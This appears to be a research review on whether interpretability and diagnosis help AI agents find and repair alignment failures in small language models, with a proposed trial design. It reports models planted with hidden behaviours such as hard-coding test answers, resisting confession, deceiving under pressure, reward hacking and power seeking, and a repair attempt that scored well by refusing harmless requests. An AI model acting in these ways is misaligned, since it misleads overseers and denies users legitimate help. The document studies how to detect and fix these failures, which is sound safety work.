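| Summaries of earlier automated conversations | 30.9% |
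| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. The interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost 4 points on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

Some of the failures came from how the agent used the tools. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. In another case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of such problems, but the agent didn't turn this clue into a hypothesis and went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

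The comparison has two weaknesses. Haiku 4.5 is much less capable than current models, which may use the same clues better. The agent's budget also left out the output of its tools, so the helper model's work on the three best methods wasn't counted.

Other 2026 trials also had mixed results. *Pando* (2026) trained models to follow randomly chosen decision rules, then tested whether interpretability methods helped predict the models' decisions. It compared these methods with others that had the same budget and the same questions and answers, but no access to the models' internals. When a model explained its decisions truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as every interpretability method. Some interpretability methods helped when the explanations were missing or misleading.

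*How to train your model organism* (2026) had agents look for biases planted in models for clinical tasks. All three interpretability tools helped the agents find racial bias, but one of them, steering, made the agents worse at finding age bias. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, which describe a model's internal activity in words, did not clearly help investigating agents.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) questions whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Even if they do, these trials measure how well agents find a behaviour or predict a model's decisions, not how well anyone fixes the behaviour.

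### AI agents that repair models

Chen and colleagues, whose short training runs came up in the earlier cost calculation, had agents look for repairs. They chose ten known failures and paired each with a small model that still showed it, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents worked in a loop:

1. Four agents read the published research on the failure and write a shared survey of it.
2. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts. Each chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before training anything.
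3. A monitor checks the code. It rejects methods that train on the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the model and posts the result to the leaderboard, and the agent begins again.

A run lasts up to 48 hours. The score comes from three to five benchmarks for each failure. If the untrained model scores $s_0$ on a benchmark and the trained one scores $s$, the share of the gap closed is

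$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

and the overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. Suppose a method raises one benchmark from 0.50 to 0.80 and another from 0.50 to 0.55. It closes 60% of one gap and 10% of the other, but its overall score is only $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.1}$, or about 24%. An agent therefore gains little by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

The next table gives the best result for each failure from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another version of the same study.

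| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
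| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The gains mostly held up on new tests. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they almost always did better than no training in automated conversations designed to provoke each failure. These conversations are the cleanest test because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods.

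The check for side effects was weaker. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced mathematical ability, general knowledge or the ability to follow detailed instructions. But Chen and colleagues calculate that drops of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass because the tests were small. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

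### Experts with one attempt

The study also recruited 28 researchers who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while the researchers' methods closed an average of 20%.

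The researchers, however, couldn't test their ideas. They proposed a method and were scored on the result after somebody else trained it. The agents saw every result and kept the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably looked better than they were because of luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is stronger evidence that many attempts with feedback beat eight hours of expert thought without an experiment than that agents have better ideas than people.

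Next, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving the five agents in a run five different human ideas didn't help either. Those agents started with a wider range of methods but lost most of that variety after about 20 attempts.

The agents have since worked on a more realistic model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5's best method closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The released model's training had many other goals, so this result doesn't mean that 60 hours of search could replace that training.

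### Whether the agents diagnosed first

The agents in this study read the literature and gave reasons for what they tried, unlike Primer's search, which made random changes to a program. The study therefore isn't clear evidence that search works without understanding.

One of the four survey agents looked for why the failure arises, including its causes in training. The instructions to the research agents defined the failure and gave a hint for improving each benchmark. The short papers had a motivation section, which states a cause in the published examples, so at least in those the agents proposed causes before fixes. They seem to have taken the causes mostly from published research, and the loop had no step for testing a cause before training began. So a method could win even if the agent was wrong about why it worked, just as batch normalisation succeeded despite a mistaken explanation.

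The published papers on deception show why human ideas may have added so little. The best human idea and the best automated method both started from the diagnosis that the model has the correct information but reports something else under pressure, and both trained it to give the same answer with and without the pressure. The human researcher cited an earlier experiment on the same model, Gemma-2-2B, in which copying internal activity from a neutral prompt into a pressured one raised the model's resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. That experiment was good evidence for the diagnosis, but it was already public. The runs with and without human ideas also used the same kind of literature survey, so the comparison can't show how the agents would have done without a diagnosis.

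In the closest test of that, which used sycophancy and gave agents no internet access, agents with the survey closed 29.4% of the gap and agents without it closed 20.7%. But the survey covers how to fix the behavior as well as what causes it. Each figure also comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than the 8.7 percentage points between them.

Interpretability research also provided a technique. The winning method for reducing sycophancy steered the model's internal activity away from flattery to get better answers, then trained the model to give such answers without steering. It closed 26.4% of the gap, compared with 18.7% for a run that could use the same kind of training but not steering. These are single runs too, but they suggest that a tool from interpretability research can improve a fix even when nobody uses it to find the cause of the problem.

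The benchmarks already drew on a good deal of earlier analysis. For example, researchers had to separate lying from ignorance to test for deception, so the benchmark compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. When the agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it, but the same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third. Someone had to know the different forms the failure takes before search could find a general fix.

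The same was true of side effects. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt got more than twice the score of the eventual winner, partly by refusing harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had known in advance that refusing more is the easiest way to look safer, so they had added a check for it and rejected that attempt. They also acknowledge that new or rare failures may have no benchmarks, which would leave the agents with no score to improve.

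### A trial of the diagnosis itself

None of these trials varies the diagnosis while measuring the repair. One that did could reuse most of Chen and colleagues' loop. Each case would be a pair of one model and one failure, such as flattery in a particular 7-billion-parameter model. The organisers would assign each pair at random to one of three groups:

- search alone
- search with a diagnosis of that pair
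- search with a scrambled diagnosis, written for a different pair and edited to sound as if it were about this one

The trial needs the scrambled diagnosis because any confidently written page might help an agent, perhaps by making it stick to one approach. *Pando* uses misleading explanations in a similar way. Agents in both diagnosis groups should get the same warning that the diagnosis may be wrong.

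The people or agents who write the diagnoses could examine the model's outputs, training data and internals, but not the held-out tests. They would give a cause, the evidence for it and some predictions. They would not suggest a fix, because the trial would then partly measure the quality of their advice. The organisers would have to keep wrong diagnoses in the trial, because developers get wrong ones too and removing them would make analysis look more reliable than it is.

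The search-alone group should be free to read papers and follow hunches, as a good developer would without a special investigation. Because the group can read papers, the failures should be recent, naturally occurring and without a published explanation. If they were as well studied as sycophancy, all three groups would start with much the same diagnosis.

All three groups would have the same total budget, including the cost of the diagnosis. The group given the scrambled diagnosis would be charged the full cost of having one written. The cost of the diagnosis matters a great deal at current prices, because human experts are much more expensive than agents. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one research agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents use at most $960 in 48 hours, not counting the training runs. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour, and at that rate $960 would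 buy less than seven hours of an expert's time. As in the earlier cost calculation, a human diagnosis would have to save a huge number of attempts to be worthwhile on a small model. The trial should therefore include some diagnoses by AI agents, and some larger models on which each attempt takes far more computation.

The organisers should also record how the score rises during each run. They could then compare the groups after the same number of attempts, to see whether the diagnosis contained useful information, and after using the same total resources, to see whether it was worth making.

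Before any search begins, everyone should register their predictions. The analysts would write down which kinds of fix should work, which should fail and where a shallow fix would break down. For the cow classifier, they might predict that adding only beach photographs would leave it failing in snow. The organisers would register the definition of success, so that nobody could choose the most flattering measure afterwards. A reasonable definition has three parts:

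- The fix closes at least half the gap on held-out tests that include new situations.
- It costs no more than two points on tests of general ability, and the model doesn't refuse more harmless requests.
- It still works when developers apply it to the next model in the same family.

The second condition would need much larger tests than Chen and colleagues used, because theirs could miss a drop of 10 points.

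### How many pairs the trial needs

Suppose search alone succeeds on 50% of pairs and a diagnosis raises this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the number of pairs in each group must be

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.5, $p_2$ is 0.7 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.6. The numerator is about 3.72 and the denominator is 0.04, so each group needs about 93 pairs, or 279 in all. At up to $960 each, running the agents would cost up to about $270,000, plus the cost of training and scoring. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 388 pairs per group.

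AI agents can start without any memory of earlier runs, so the organisers could instead test every pair in all three groups. This needs many fewer runs if some pairs are easy and others hard whatever the agents are given. Suppose 45% of pairs are fixed with or without the diagnosis, 25% only with it, 5% only without it and 25% never. The success rates are still 70% with the diagnosis and 50% without it, but about 57 pairs are now enough, or 171 runs instead of 279. This wouldn't work with people, because they would remember what they had learned about the pair.

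The pairs should also cover many different failures. Ten failures in 28 models would make 280 pairs, but a diagnosis that helps with flattery in one model would probably help with it in most of the others. The trial would then be closer to a test of ten diagnoses than of 280.

### Which result would favour whom

| Result at equal total cost | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The diagnosis group beats both others | Finding the cause makes repairs faster or cheaper |
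| Both diagnosis groups beat search alone | Agents benefit from any plausible explanation, right or wrong |
| The diagnosis group beats the scrambled group but only ties with search alone | The diagnosis is informative but doesn't clearly repay its cost |
| The groups tie on the tests used during the search, but the diagnosis group does better on new situations or the next model | Finding the cause leads to fixes that last |
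| Search alone beats the diagnosis group | The money is better spent on more attempts |

A tie would rule out a large benefit but not a modest one, because with 93 pairs per group and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way. The result could also depend on the resources each attempt takes. Analysis might do worse than the alternative on small models but better on large ones, and the organisers should register that prediction too.

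Even a well-run trial would miss some of the benefits of analysis. It would start with a known failure and a test for it, so it would not measure how well analysis discovers failures, which is what the auditing games measure. It would also underestimate the value of a diagnosis that helps with several later models, unless the organisers followed those models for years.

Basic research would do worst. In a trial lasting a few weeks, Olsson and colleagues' study of copying in transformers would have counted only as effort spent, although other researchers later used it to design new layers. If its results had already been public, every group could have used them, including the one searching alone.
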